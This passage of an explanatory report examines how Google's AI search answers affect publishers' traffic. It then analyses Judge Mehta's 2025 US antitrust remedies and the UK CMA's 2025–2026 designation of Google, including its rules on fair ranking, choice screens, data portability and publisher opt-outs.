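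Links inside the summaries do bring some readers. The click rate on them more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025, though from a low starting point, according to Google data that the CMA cites. The CMA suggests that Google's changes to how it displays sources may be part of the reason. In an article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that these links received about 8% of all clicks.

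Searchers reported no benefit from the summaries. At the end of the study, both groups gave Google Search an average of about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, and their ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it were also nearly the same. Those who had used AI Mode gave it 2.9 for satisfaction. However, a survey may miss small time savings, because few people would remember saving a few seconds when filling in a questionnaire. The CMA calculated that even a few extra seconds per affected search could cost UK users time worth millions of pounds a year.

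### Revenue and the supply of new pages

The experiments counted clicks, so estimating lost revenue requires more assumptions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated how much revenue Wikipedia would lose if it carried advertising. They assumed that each lost visit meant one fewer page view and that a thousand page views earn between about $9 and $31, which gives a loss of $10.8 million to $37.1 million a year.

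In the UK, the CMA estimated that publishers earn about £3.5 billion a year online, or up to £9 billion by another method. It calculated that if its proposed rule protected even 0.2% of this revenue, publishers would be £6 million to £17 million a year better off. It did not publish an estimate of how much revenue AI answers have cost them.

The CMA assumes in its calculation that revenue changes in proportion to traffic. On that assumption, if every UK publisher had the gardening site's 14% fall in search clicks, together they would lose between £140 million and £350 million a year. This is an illustration of scale rather than an estimate, since it treats the invented 30% share as typical and assumes that every publisher depends on Google as much as 13 news publishers do. The figure may be too high for shops, whose customers' searches rarely trigger a summary, and too low for newspapers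 that rely on subscriptions. Agarwal and Sen point out that a visit can turn an occasional reader into a subscriber and helps a publisher learn what its audience wants, and that the advertising revenue from one page reflects neither benefit. The CMA also saw an internal document in which a large online news publisher expected to lose a significant number of subscriptions because of reduced search traffic.

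More broadly, publishers claim that lost income will mean fewer and worse pages, eventually leaving Google's AI with less to summarise. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The CMA cites a report on the British press that linked falling revenue to cuts in frontline journalism, but it dates from 2018, before AI answers existed. Earlier research on Wikipedia suggests that volunteers are more willing to write and maintain articles that many people read.

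The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two that found people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, after ChatGPT appeared. A 2025 paper by Lyu and colleagues found that popular, recently created Wikipedia articles lost more readers if they resembled what ChatGPT would write. It found weaker evidence that volunteers edited them less. Reddit's extra comments suggest the opposite effect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure whether Wikipedia had fewer or worse articles after AI Overviews arrived, and their data end after eight months, which is probably too soon to show such a change.

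## The US search remedies of 2025

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly through default deals. The Justice Department and the states that had sued with it proposed remedies in November 2024, and Google responded in December. Mehta heard nearly 50 witnesses in Washington between 22 April and 9 May 2025. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 2 September, set out his decisions and reasons. The binding orders followed on 5 December in the same court's *Final Judgment* (2025), which was to take effect 60 days later and last six years.

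Google wanted a three-year order that did little more than forbid exclusive contracts. The plaintiffs wanted an order lasting up to ten years, with a long list of measures that they said would work only together.

| What the plaintiffs asked for | What Mehta ordered |
|---|---|
| Immediate sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Sale of Android if competition had not revived after five years | Refused |
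| A ban on nearly all search-related payments to browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks | Refused for now |
| A ban on exclusive deals, which Google also offered | Granted, and every default deal must end within a year |
| Regular copies of data from Google's index, including ranking signals | A smaller set, handed over once |
| Data on what users search for and click, and data used to train AI models for search | Search and click data at least twice; no AI training data |
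| Google's search results for rivals to show as their own, for ten years and at cost | Five years, at commercial prices, for at most 40% of a rival's US queries in the first year |
| Screens asking users to choose a search engine | Refused |
| A right for publishers to opt out, product by product | Refused |
| An expert committee to help enforce the order | Granted |

Most of the refusals follow from the rule that an antitrust remedy must fit the violation the plaintiffs proved. A US court may use a remedy to reopen a closed market, stop the illegal conduct from recurring, and take away its "fruits", meaning the advantages it brought. Here the violation was a set of contracts with the companies that distribute search engines. Mehta found that its fruits were years of freedom from competition, extra revenue, and above all scale, the huge volume of searches from which Google learns. A break-up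 also required a clear sign that the illegal conduct was a significant cause of the monopoly, a standard the federal appeals court in Washington had set in the Microsoft case.

### How chatbots changed the case

Chatbots had seemed a distant threat to Google at the first trial, but they were central to the remedies hearing from the first witness. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive testifying for Google, said that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years and that chatbots were the likely reason. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT was handling about 1.2 billion queries a day and Google's Gemini app about 140 million.

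Google argued that Mehta could not include AI products in the remedy because they lay outside the markets in which he had found a monopoly. Mehta again relied on the Microsoft litigation, in which the court had extended its order to newer technology that worked similarly to the products Microsoft had suppressed and had a reasonable chance of weakening Microsoft's monopoly. He thought chatbots met that test because people use them, like search engines, to get answers on almost any subject. Google had also weakened its own argument by building AI Overviews and AI Mode into Search.

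Mehta thought that competition from chatbots was not yet correcting the market. Microsoft had added AI to Bing and believed that it had closed the quality gap with Google on desktop computers, yet no new distributor had made Bing its default. Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI, had shut down because it could not get enough distribution. AI Overviews may have strengthened Google, whose US searches rose by 1.5% to 2% after it introduced them.

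### Why Google kept Chrome and may go on paying

About a fifth of US searches go through copies of Chrome that people have downloaded, which have Google as the default search engine. A new owner could have offered that position to another search engine, but the plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that selling Chrome would shift only about 7% of the market from Google to its rivals.

Mehta thought the plaintiffs had overreached. They had not claimed that Google's use of its own search engine in Chrome was illegal, and he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the contracts, since Google also had the best search engine. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the US, the only country the case covered. Chrome also depends on Google's servers, security systems and engineers, and he expected it to be a worse browser if it were separated from Google. The Android proposal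 had even less support, as nobody presented evidence that a sale was feasible and Chipty agreed that the idea "seemed to go too far".

Opponents of break-ups welcomed the opinion. The think tank ITIF (2025) predicted that Mehta's analysis would make a forced sale unlikely in the advertising-technology case too, and a year later Judge Brinkema declined to order one. Moss (2025), in *Court Highlights DOJ Overreach and Refocuses on Consumer Welfare*, saw the opinion as a check on a Justice Department that wanted to "restructure and quasi-regulate" search.

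The decision on the payment ban was much closer. Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021. The plaintiffs argued that without that money, Apple and the other partners would have a reason to deal with rivals, and Apple might even build its own search engine. Chipty estimated that 31% of the market could shift to competitors. Mehta found her figure speculative but called the bases for a ban "sound".

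The judge worried about how distributors would respond immediately to a ban on Google's payments. If Apple kept Google because its customers preferred it, Google would keep the same position and save billions of dollars. If Apple switched, a weaker search engine would probably pay it less, and many users would go back to Google anyway. Mozilla said the lost income could put its Firefox browser out of business. Samsung warned that phones could become more expensive or have fewer features. One economic study before the court modelled Bing as the default in desktop browsers. In the model, Google's share fell substantially, but users as a whole were worse off because many who preferred Google did not change the setting back.

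The plaintiffs replied that these costs were short-term, and that an order allowing the payments to continue would preserve the status quo. Mehta conceded much of this, agreeing that Google could still pay more than anyone else and that distributors would have good reason to stay with it. He accepted the risk because hundreds of billions of dollars were going into AI, which gave him "hope" that Google would not simply outbid a better product.

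This is the weakest step in Mehta's reasoning. Elsewhere in the opinion he found that AI had not fundamentally changed how the search market worked, and a rival with plenty of capital still has to earn enough from each search to match Google's offer. If the other remedies do not substantially restore competition, he is prepared to reconsider a ban on payments, or a lesser rule that would let Google pay for distribution but not for being the default.

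### One-year deals, and how they reach Gemini

Google can still pay for default placement, but no longer for exclusivity. It may not withhold its Play Store from a phone maker that leaves out Google Search, Chrome or the Gemini app. It also may not make payment for one product depend on the placement of another, or require a partner to keep a competing search engine, browser or chatbot off its devices. The final judgment treats every phone as a separate device, even phones of the same model, so Samsung could put different search engines on two Galaxy S25 phones without losing Google's payments for both. Apple can likewise choose one search engine for Safari's private mode and another for ordinary browsing.

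Any deal that pays for the placement of Google's search, browser or AI products in the US can also last no longer than a year. Google had offered annual flexibility only to browser makers. It argued that its contracts with phone makers and mobile networks no longer needed a time limit once the exclusive terms had gone. Mehta disagreed because the length of the contracts had itself helped to shut rivals out.

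Google had already accepted that the ban on exclusive deals should cover Gemini. Weeks before the hearing, it had written to three Android partners to waive terms that restricted them from installing other companies' AI assistants. But Google's proposed definition of rival products covered only stand-alone mobile chatbots, and Mehta thought its definition of its own assistant was also too narrow. The judgment applies to any Google product that uses generative AI and has answering a wide range of questions as a main function, which probably includes AI Mode as well as the Gemini app.

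These rules govern deals with other companies, though, and Google doesn't need a deal to put an AI answer on its own results page. The judgment mentions AI Overviews only once, to clarify that its rules on search advertising cover ads that appear with them.

### Sharing the data, step by step

Because Google could go on paying for defaults, Mehta thought its rivals would have to compete on quality, which required data. Witnesses described an "80–20 problem". A new company can fairly quickly build an index that answers 80% of searches. The other 20% are rare questions whose answers are often on obscure pages, and Google's lead in data matters most for these. Cue said a weaker search index was the only thing keeping AI companies from challenging Google for the default position in Safari.

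A company must first become a "qualified competitor" by meeting data security standards, accepting audits, posing no risk to US national security, and showing the plaintiffs that it plans to invest and compete. The plaintiffs' draft covered firms that planned to compete in the search markets, which might have excluded OpenAI because a chatbot does many things besides search. Mehta added AI products to the definition of a competitor and changed "compete in" to "compete in or with" so that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could apply. At a hearing on 8 October, Justice Department lawyer David Dahlquist urged Mehta not to place too many limits on who could qualify, Courthouse News reported. Under the final terms, a company must renew its certification every year.

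Within 30 days of certification, Google must hand over its data about the pages in its index. For the newspaper's hosepipe article, a competitor would receive an identifying number, a note of any duplicates, the web address, the dates when Google first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score, and a marker for the type of device the page suits. It would not receive the article itself, so it would have to fetch the text with its own crawler, which the newspaper could refuse. Under the judgment, this data sharing is not intended to transfer anyone else's intellectual property rights.

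Mehta had removed Google's quality and popularity scores from this list, because the quality scores depend more on engineering than on user data and the plaintiffs had explained too little about the popularity scores. He also refused access to the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of five billion people, places and things. His written opinion limited the index data to a single snapshot for each company, enough to start building an index but not enough to keep relying on Google's.

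The records of what people do when they search are more sensitive. One set comes from Glue, a system that logs each query with the searcher's location and device, the results Google showed, and what the person clicked or hovered over. The other is the search data used to train RankEmbed, an AI ranking model that is especially good at handling rare questions. Google must share the records but not the models. It has to provide them at least twice because the data becomes outdated, and Mehta will decide the final number later.

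He left out the data that Google uses to train Gemini models for search. The plaintiffs had not shown that this data gave Google's AI products an advantage, and Google's models did no better than competitors' on tests of factual accuracy.

User data must be made anonymous before Google releases it. Deleting names is not enough, because a search about a rare illness from a small town may identify the person who typed it. Privacy experts for both sides agreed on some methods that could help, such as adding random errors, making details less specific, and releasing a record only if enough people share its features. The plaintiffs choose the safeguards with the expert committee's advice, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place.

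The safeguards could also make the data much less useful. When Google released search data earlier under the EU's Digital Markets Act, its privacy filters removed 99% of the queries. Competitors most need the rare queries, which are also the hardest to anonymize. How much the order helps will therefore depend heavily on the choice of safeguards, a technical decision that Mehta left for later.

Google may charge only the marginal cost of the data, meaning the extra cost of supplying one more copy. Mehta chose this price because no market for such data seemed to exist and Google had offered no other way to value it. Each recipient must sign a licence that bars it from selling or passing on the data without permission. Recipients may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product.

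Google objected that sharing would discourage innovation because it would have to give away the results of its work and its rivals could copy instead of inventing. Mehta limited the amount and frequency of sharing in response, but he doubted that Google would neglect the business that earns most of its money, especially during a race to build AI products that depend on search. Google also warned that rivals could use the click data to imitate its rankings. Google's expert, James Allan, said he had considered whether competitors could improve, not whether they could match Google. Mehta saw improvement as the purpose of the order.

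The opposite criticism, that the data will change little, is harder to dismiss. The study that modelled Bing as a default also estimated that Google's records of rare searches would raise the share of Bing's users who clicked on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%, and Bing's market share by about one percentage point. Mehta noted that the study covered desktop computers, where Bing is strongest, and that smaller search engines, or Bing on phones, might gain more.

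### Borrowing Google's results

Google must also syndicate its results, supplying them for competitors to show on their own pages, because an index takes years to build and people who get poor answers from a new search engine may never come back. A licence lasts five years and covers Google's ranked web results along with the maps, images and similar features that it already licenses to others. In the first year a competitor may use these results for up to 40% of its US queries, and the limit then falls. Mehta based the 40% limit on a finding that nearly 39% of desktop searches on Bing were queries made fewer than 100 times in a year.

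The plaintiffs wanted Google to supply the results at marginal cost. Brave, a small company that built its own index and sells results from it, told the court that such a price would ruin its business and fill the market with rebranded copies of Google. Mehta found this compelling. Competitors will pay ordinary commercial prices, which also gives them a reason to stop relying on Google.

AI companies get less from this part of the order than they wanted. Mehta refused to include FastSearch, the quick, abbreviated results that Google uses to ground its Gemini models. Competitors are entitled to the least restrictive terms in any of Google's existing licences, so whether a chatbot can ground its answers in the ordinary syndicated results depends on those licences. Google was already supplying search results to Meta for grounding but had turned down a similar request from OpenAI.

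That question matters to publishers because, if the licences do allow grounding, other companies' AI could use Google's results to answer questions from publishers' pages. The section on data sharing has a clause protecting other people's intellectual property, but the section on syndication has no similar clause.

A five-person technical committee will help the plaintiffs enforce the judgment. The Justice Department, the Colorado-led group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. Google pays for the committee and must let it inspect source code and interview staff. In a brief filed on 17 September, Google (2025) called the plaintiffs' plans for unlimited compliance reports, interviews and document requests unreasonable, but the final judgment kept broad powers of this kind. Mehta left many other details for later, including how fast the syndication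 limit falls.

### The refused publisher opt-out

Anyone may complain to the committee if Google breaks the judgment, but few of its terms protect publishers. To help publishers, the plaintiffs had asked Mehta to bar Google from signing exclusive deals for their content, or deals guaranteeing it terms as good as any competitor's. He refused because nobody had shown him an exclusive deal. Google's economist, Lorin Hitt, testified that "everybody's working with everybody else" and that guarantees of equal terms were common and sometimes helped competition.

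The other proposal addressed publishers' central complaint by requiring Google to let them refuse particular uses of their content, separately for each product. The newspaper, for instance, could have let Google crawl its hosepipe article for the search index without letting it use the article to train an AI model.

Most of the plaintiffs' evidence came from Google itself. Liz Reid confirmed that Google-Extended did not cover AI Overviews or the fine-tuning of search models. Other Google witnesses testified about what a site risks if it refuses crawling altogether. The plaintiffs called no publishers as witnesses. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers, filed a brief about falling traffic, formally in support of neither side, but such a brief is argument rather than testimony. The plaintiffs also could not have used the strongest study of lost clicks, because Agarwal and Sen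 did not run their experiment until early 2026.

Mehta called publishers' loss of traffic an "increasingly existential problem" and wrote that they were "caught between a rock and a hard place". But he refused the opt-out because he had no testimony from publishers, and "there can be no cure without evidence to support it."

Better evidence would not have been enough, because Mehta also found that the proposal did not fit the violation. Google had broken the law through its contracts with companies that distribute search engines. A court can forbid a monopolist to repeat its illegal acts or do something of the same type, which is why the order could cover deals for Gemini. But denying publishers a choice over the use of their content in AI answers is a different type of conduct from paying Apple to make Google the default search engine. Mehta also thought the proposal would make the court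 act too much like a regulator.

A serious counterargument is that Google's ability to use publishers' pages as it likes is one of the fruits of the violation, just as its user data is. Publishers cannot refuse Google because it dominates search, and Mehta had found that the illegal contracts helped to preserve that dominance.

The plaintiffs used a similar argument to seek the Knowledge Graph. They said Google's size led publishers to admit its crawler while blocking its rivals' crawlers, which gave Google material that others couldn't get. Mehta found little evidence of how often this happened. He also held that the information local businesses send to Google because it is popular was only remotely connected to the contracts. The user data was more closely connected because the defaults had added to it. Publishers' dependence on Google is at least one step further from the contracts, so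 he would probably have rejected their version too.

Mehta did not decide whether Google's use of publishers' pages is lawful under US antitrust law, because the plaintiffs had not accused Google of breaking the law in that way. Anyone who wants a US court to order an opt-out will have to prove that Google's treatment of publishers is itself a violation. The CMA, which had designated Google two months before Mehta signed the judgment, did not have to prove a violation.

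## The UK designation of Google and its rules on ranking, choice and data

The UK's new regime for digital markets came into force on 1 January 2025. On 14 January, the CMA opened an investigation into Google's search business, with a legal limit of nine months. It requested information from 80 companies and other organisations, published a provisional decision in June and heard Google's reply in July. On 10 October 2025 it gave Google strategic market status, which lasts until 10 October 2030 and allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements.

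### The two tests

Strategic market status applies to a specific activity, not a whole company. In *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), the CMA defined the activity as a service that searches the web "to return information on any subject", together with the advertising Google sells to reach its users.

Google had to meet two tests to be designated. The first is substantial and entrenched market power. Power is substantial if the firm faces no strong competition, and entrenched if the CMA judges that it is likely to last, looking at least five years ahead. The second is a position of strategic significance, which requires meeting any one of four conditions. The CMA relied on two of them, Google's size and the number of other businesses that depend on it. The average person in the UK makes between five and ten Google searches a day, and in 2024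 more than 200,000 firms spent over £10 billion on Google's search advertising.

The evidence also pointed strongly to market power. Google had handled more than 90% of queries to conventional search engines since at least 2018, while Bing had less than 5%. No conventional rival had grown much relative to Google for at least fifteen years. Almost all the small ones license results or advertisements from Google or Microsoft, which limits how different they can be. The CMA calculated that in 2024 Google earned at least £3 billion to £4 billion from UK search beyond a normal return on its capital.

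Google argued that the CMA had to show power at least equal to "dominance" in ordinary UK competition law. The CMA replied that Parliament had written a different test, which does not require a regulator to define a market first. Google also accused the CMA of reversing the burden of proof. Under the CMA's guidance, a firm's substantial power today generally supports a finding that the power is entrenched if no clear and convincing evidence suggests it will fade. The CMA said it had weighed the evidence on the balance of probabilities with no presumption either way. Even so, its approach favours designation when the future is hard to predict, and in 2025 AI made the future of search very hard to predict.

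### Chatbots as competitors

The CMA found that ChatGPT received 10% to 15% as many UK queries as Google Search in June 2025, up from less than 5% in December 2024. Because that count included requests to write code or draft letters, the CMA made a second count of only the queries for which AI assistants looked something up in a search index. These came to no more than 5% of Google's volume. Google also showed AI Overviews in the UK more often than people sent ChatGPT queries of any kind.

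The CMA's figure of more than 90% for Google counts AI queries only if they use search, so it probably understates the competition. A question that ChatGPT answers from its training alone might once have gone to Google. The share of ChatGPT queries that used search was also rising quickly, from between 1% and 2% in September 2024 to between 5% and 10% by June 2025.

A survey of smartphone owners was consistent with the query counts. For at least one of four kinds of search task, 17% said they would most often use an AI assistant, and 97% a conventional search engine. In separate interviews, people who used assistants said they still used search engines too, sometimes to check the assistant's answers.

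Google pointed to the assistants' rapid growth and the money invested in them, and complained that the CMA had not examined market projections or research spending. The CMA accepted that some assistants were an "emerging competitive threat", but found it unclear whether they would become a lasting one. They would need data, infrastructure and a way to reach users, all of which Google already has. Google can also add AI to a page that people already visit, while people have to go elsewhere to use ChatGPT. Judge Mehta had reached much the same view in Washington a month earlier.

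### Why AI Mode is inside and Gemini is outside

The designation covers everything Google Search returns, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google agreed, telling the CMA that both are "deeply embedded within the Search infrastructure", and nobody who responded to the consultations disagreed. The CMA also included the Discover feed, the Top Stories box and the News tab. It left out the separate Google News app and website, which do not search the whole web.

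The Gemini assistant was the hardest to classify. It can base its answers on Google Search results combined with other material, but does so for only a minority of prompts. The CMA concluded that Gemini uses Google Search in these cases, and that this connection alone does not make it a search service. Some people use Gemini much like a search engine, but the CMA found the evidence on usage mixed, and Gemini received less than 1% as many queries as Google Search.

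Gemini and AI Mode differ little technically, since both rely on grounding. The CMA's screenshots showed a Gemini answer with a "More" button that opened Google's results page. The stronger reasons for treating the two products differently are that AI Mode sits inside Search, where Google presents it as search, and that few people used Gemini. Both circumstances could change, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that Google could easily alter several of the features the CMA had relied on.

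The CMA promised to hold a public consultation before extending the designation to Gemini. It might do so if people use Gemini more for searching, if its uses change, or if Google ties it more closely to Search. Google wanted a narrower trigger, such as requiring Gemini to share Search's branding, access and revenue model and to lead the market for assistants, but the CMA refused. Any extension would cover only Gemini's use for search, and regulating AI assistants as a separate business would require a new investigation. The CMA can still write rules that affect Gemini where Google might use its power in search to help Gemini, and its publisher rule of June 2026 covers AI services outside Search.

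### Fair ranking

The CMA proposed four conduct requirements on 28 January 2026. It imposed the publisher rule on 3 June and the rules on fair ranking and data portability on 17 June. The rule on user choice remains a proposal.

Publishers had told the CMA that Google might move sites up or down for unfair reasons, changed its ranking systems with little warning and gave them no effective way to complain. The rule explained in the CMA's decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective criteria such as relevance and quality. Google may not consider whether a site advertises with it, has a commercial deal with it or has exercised legal rights against it. The CMA's factsheet, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), adds that Google may not consider whether a publisher has kept its content out of Google's AI. If the newspaper in the earlier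 example withdraws its hosepipe article from AI answers, Google cannot move the ordinary link down the page in response.

According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, the rule also covers how Google ranks and presents unpaid results within AI Overviews and AI Mode, even if a different system does that ranking. It also covers where ordinary results appear relative to AI answers and other features. Google may build a flights box that contains only its own data, but it must place the box using the same criteria it applies to everything else. Advertisements are exempt.

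It is uncertain how much this will constrain the position of AI Overviews. Google has to treat its own products like "equivalent" products from other companies, and a newspaper article is not obviously equivalent to an AI summary. Google could probably defend the top position by showing that searchers find the summary useful. This is a significant gap for publishers, because Agarwal and Sen found that nearly all the lost clicks came from searches with the summary at the top.

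Google also won an exemption for new features. For up to six months after introducing a feature in the UK, Google need not treat its own products and other companies' equally, as far as this is strictly necessary to find out how useful the feature is and where it belongs. Google wanted the exemption to cover improvements to existing features too, and wanted to extend it by simply notifying the CMA. The CMA instead requires Google to ask for approval in both cases. AI Overviews and AI Mode have been available in the UK for more than six months, so Google would need approval to use the exemption for changes to either. Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* quotes the Professional Publishers Association as saying the exemption still "gives Google too much room".

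Google must also publish an explanation of how it ranks results and give notice of important changes. Publishers get at least 30 business days' notice of changes they can prepare for, such as by removing code that interferes with a browser's back button, and 15 business days' notice of broad updates they can't prepare for. Google does not have to announce everyday adjustments or reveal details that would help people manipulate the results.

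### How complaints work

The rule gives publishers three channels, each for a different problem.

| Problem | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| An important ranking change harms a UK market in a way that Google did not intend | Accept feedback. If 50 publishers respond within 30 business days of the rollout's completion, send the details to the CMA |
| Google's staff penalise a site by hand, for example for spam | Reconsider on request and normally give a full reply within 14 business days |
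| Google's staff remove a site from the index altogether | Offer an alternative dispute settlement process, as it already does in the EU |

After 50 complaints, the CMA decides whether there may be harm to a market and, if so, discusses remedies with Google. Separate titles owned by one company count as separate publishers, so a large newspaper group could supply many of the 50. The CMA had first proposed that Google investigate the harm itself and publish a report. Google objected that this was the regulator's job, and the CMA agreed.

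An individual publisher gets little help when an algorithm moves its pages down the results, which is the most common problem. The publisher has no right to a reconsideration because no Google employee has penalised the site by hand. The feedback channel also excludes complaints that are only about one publisher's ranking relative to another's.

Google said the CMA had no evidence that Google's existing complaints processes were inadequate, and that it had underestimated the rule's costs and overstated its benefits. The CMA replied that the benefits would exceed the costs if the rule made Google's search service even 0.01% more valuable. But it dropped its plan for an initial independent audit, which several publishers had supported and Google had called unnecessary. Google must instead submit a compliance plan, then report every six months in the first year and normally once a year after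 that. The duties begin on 17 December 2026 and will also cover the redesign of Search that Google announced in May.

### Data portability

The data portability rule took effect in September 2026, three months after the CMA imposed it. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, people in the UK can authorise another company to receive the data Google holds from their signed-in searches. Google must provide the tools free of charge. It may do this by extending the tool it built for the EU's Digital Markets Act, and the UK duty covers only data that the EU duty also covers.

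Google already offered a data-porting tool in the UK voluntarily, so the main change is that it can no longer withdraw the tool. The CMA expects rewards schemes and companies that provide discount codes or personalised offers to use it. A rival search engine could also use it to personalise results for a new customer. But each person must consent to share their data, so a rival would need an enormous number of people to take part before it learned much about rare searches. The US judgment addresses this problem more directly.

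### Choice screens, and whether AI assistants may appear

The user choice proposal concerns default settings, which are also the subject of the American case. Google is normally the preset search engine on Android phones and in Chrome, and very few people change it. Android phones in the UK already show some users a screen asking them to choose a search engine. The January proposal would have legally required those screens and extended them to Chrome. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' summary, *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, people would see the screen when they set up an Android phone or first opened Chrome, and at least once a year after that. The draft would also have required a single Android setting for changing the default and stopped Chrome from asking people who had switched whether they wanted to go back to Google.

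The CMA told a meeting of interested companies in February that it had picked Chrome and the search box on Android home screens because most queries come through them. The consumer group Which? (2026) wanted the draft changed so that anyone who chose another search engine would automatically get that company's search box on the home screen.

On 23 September 2026 the CMA published a stronger version that would allow AI assistants onto the choice screens. Its June 2025 plan had mentioned that possibility, but the January draft was about search engines. Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android* (2026) reported that the CMA attributed the change to "rapid developments" in how people look for information, including their use of ChatGPT and Perplexity in place of search engines. An assistant would have to meet technical and security criteria. *Google faces 12-slot UK search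 choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the screen would have 12 places and that people using Chrome on a computer or an iPhone could not skip it. These users would also get a trial period of at least a week.

This reasoning is in slight tension with the designation. In October 2025 the CMA found that assistants handled few real searches, but less than a year later it proposed to list them beside search engines. The two positions are compatible, because the CMA left Gemini out based on how people used Gemini, not ChatGPT. But if people are replacing search engines with assistants, the CMA has more reason to reconsider Gemini's exclusion.

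Comments closed on 9 October, and the CMA published them on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reported that Google opposed including AI assistants. In 2025, however, Google had told the CMA that the regulator was underrating them as competitors. OpenAI supported wider eligibility. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that markets itself on privacy, warned that the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps. That would weaken the screen's purpose, since ChatGPT needs the publicity less than a little-known search engine does. *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the CMA was still analysing the responses in November.

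### What the package leaves alone

Choice screens may not change much even if the CMA imposes them. According to the CMA's designation decision, most people who get to choose a default still end up with Google. Some surely prefer it, but others may never have heard of the alternatives, which is why the proposal would repeat the screen every year and offer a trial. The proposal also leaves out Safari, although the CMA had identified Google's payments to Apple as one of the main barriers to competition.

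Critics say the whole package is too weak to help Google's rivals. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) concluded that the evidence suggested the proposals would "fail to promote fair dealing and open choices" among search providers. Academics at SCiDA, a research project on digital competition, called the package carefully calibrated but reported a widespread worry that Google would interpret vague requirements in ways that limited their effect on competition.

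In its February response, Google objected that some of the requirements would have disproportionate and harmful consequences for users, publishers and its own ability to invest in the UK. Google (2026) was milder in public, saying in March that it supported the CMA's aims of fairness and publisher choice.

The critics are right about data, because the CMA found that rivals lack the click records and the index they need to compete, yet none of its rules requires Google to supply either in bulk. The US judgment and the EU's orders of July 2026 both require Google to share search data. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), a blog post accompanying the January proposals, the CMA said that measures outside its early priorities would stay on hold while it assessed what the American and European cases meant for the UK. A search engine that improves with data obtained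 under the US judgment might also serve British users better, but the CMA wrote in October 2025 that the effect of foreign cases on Google's position in the UK was highly uncertain.

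## The UK publisher rule of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed the rule on AI answers, its first conduct requirement for any company. The rule lets publishers stay in Google's ordinary results while keeping their text out of the AI answer above those results, a choice the newspaper with the hosepipe article did not have.

The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* sets out the binding text in nine numbered paragraphs ("CR" is short for conduct requirement). The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* describes the conduct the regulator expects. Google may depart from the notes if it can show that its own approach satisfies the notice, so the notice binds Google more firmly than the notes do.

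The CMA explained its reasons in a decision published the same day. It did not order Google to pay publishers. It also did not require Google to run a separate crawler for AI, which it judged about as effective as better controls but more costly. Google had announced in March that it was developing a way for sites to opt out of AI features in Search, and the CMA took this as a sign that compliance was unlikely to be very burdensome. Google complained that the CMA had overstated the rule's benefits by relying on the disputed figure for publishers' referrals. The CMA replied that the benefits it had left out of its calculation were larger than any such error, and it gathered no further evidence on the point.

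### Four uses, two controls

Google must let publishers withhold pages from training and grounding, both inside and outside Search. The duty applies to any page Google collected with a crawler that serves Search. The CMA expects Google to provide two controls for these four uses.

| What Google does with the page | Control | Smallest unit a publisher can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the models behind its AI services outside Search | Google-Extended | Not specified |
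| Grounds answers in the Gemini assistant and similar services | Google-Extended | Not specified |
| Trains or fine-tunes the models that write AI answers in Search | Google-Extended, with a wider scope than before | Not specified |
| Grounds AI answers in Search | A new control | A directory from 3 December 2026; a single page from 3 March 2027 |

Many publishers wanted to split these choices further, so that a newspaper could accept grounding, which at least produces a link, but refuse training, which does not. Google called this free-riding, because publishers would keep the traffic from AI products while withholding the material that makes those products possible. The CMA kept Google-Extended as a single switch for a different reason. It had seen no evidence that splitting the control was necessary to address its concerns about Google's advantage over other AI companies and publishers'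 confusion over what Google-Extended covered.

A publisher that wants to keep its pages from being used to fine-tune Google's search models has to use Google-Extended, which also removes those pages from the Gemini assistant's answers. Publishers lose little from this while few people use Gemini for searching, but they will lose more if more people do.

Several publishers also asked for separate controls over AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are so prominent that a publisher may feel unable to leave them, and with a single control that publisher has to stay in AI Mode too. Google replied that Search is one integrated product. The CMA accepted that separate controls could work, but thought they might be more of a burden for Google and could make the choice too complicated for publishers. The concern about complexity is reasonable for a hobby site but less convincing for a newspaper group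 that employs people to manage its search traffic. Google could also have offered one main switch with optional separate settings beneath it.

The CMA also wanted to stop Google from choosing which future products the controls covered. It expects the controls to apply to any service that answers queries with a substantial amount of AI-generated output based on publishers' pages, whatever Google calls it. In its January draft, the CMA expected Google to extend the controls to new services when it released them. The final notes also cover services in development, because Google trains a model before it releases the product.

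The rule gives publishers an opt-out, so Google may keep using the pages of any site whose owner does nothing. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, wanted Google to get publishers' express consent first, much as websites must get their visitors' consent under data protection law. Others linked the same demand to copyright, which the CMA had kept separate from the rule. The CMA left the opt-out unchanged.

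### Why the CMA added fine-tuning

The January draft would have let publishers refuse the use of their content for grounding inside Search, but not for fine-tuning search models. The CMA reasoned at the time that AI answers closely follow the pages Google retrieves for a question. Google says it uses the same models to rank results. It also told the CMA that separating "generative" models from "ranking" models would be a false dichotomy and would probably force it to maintain duplicate models.

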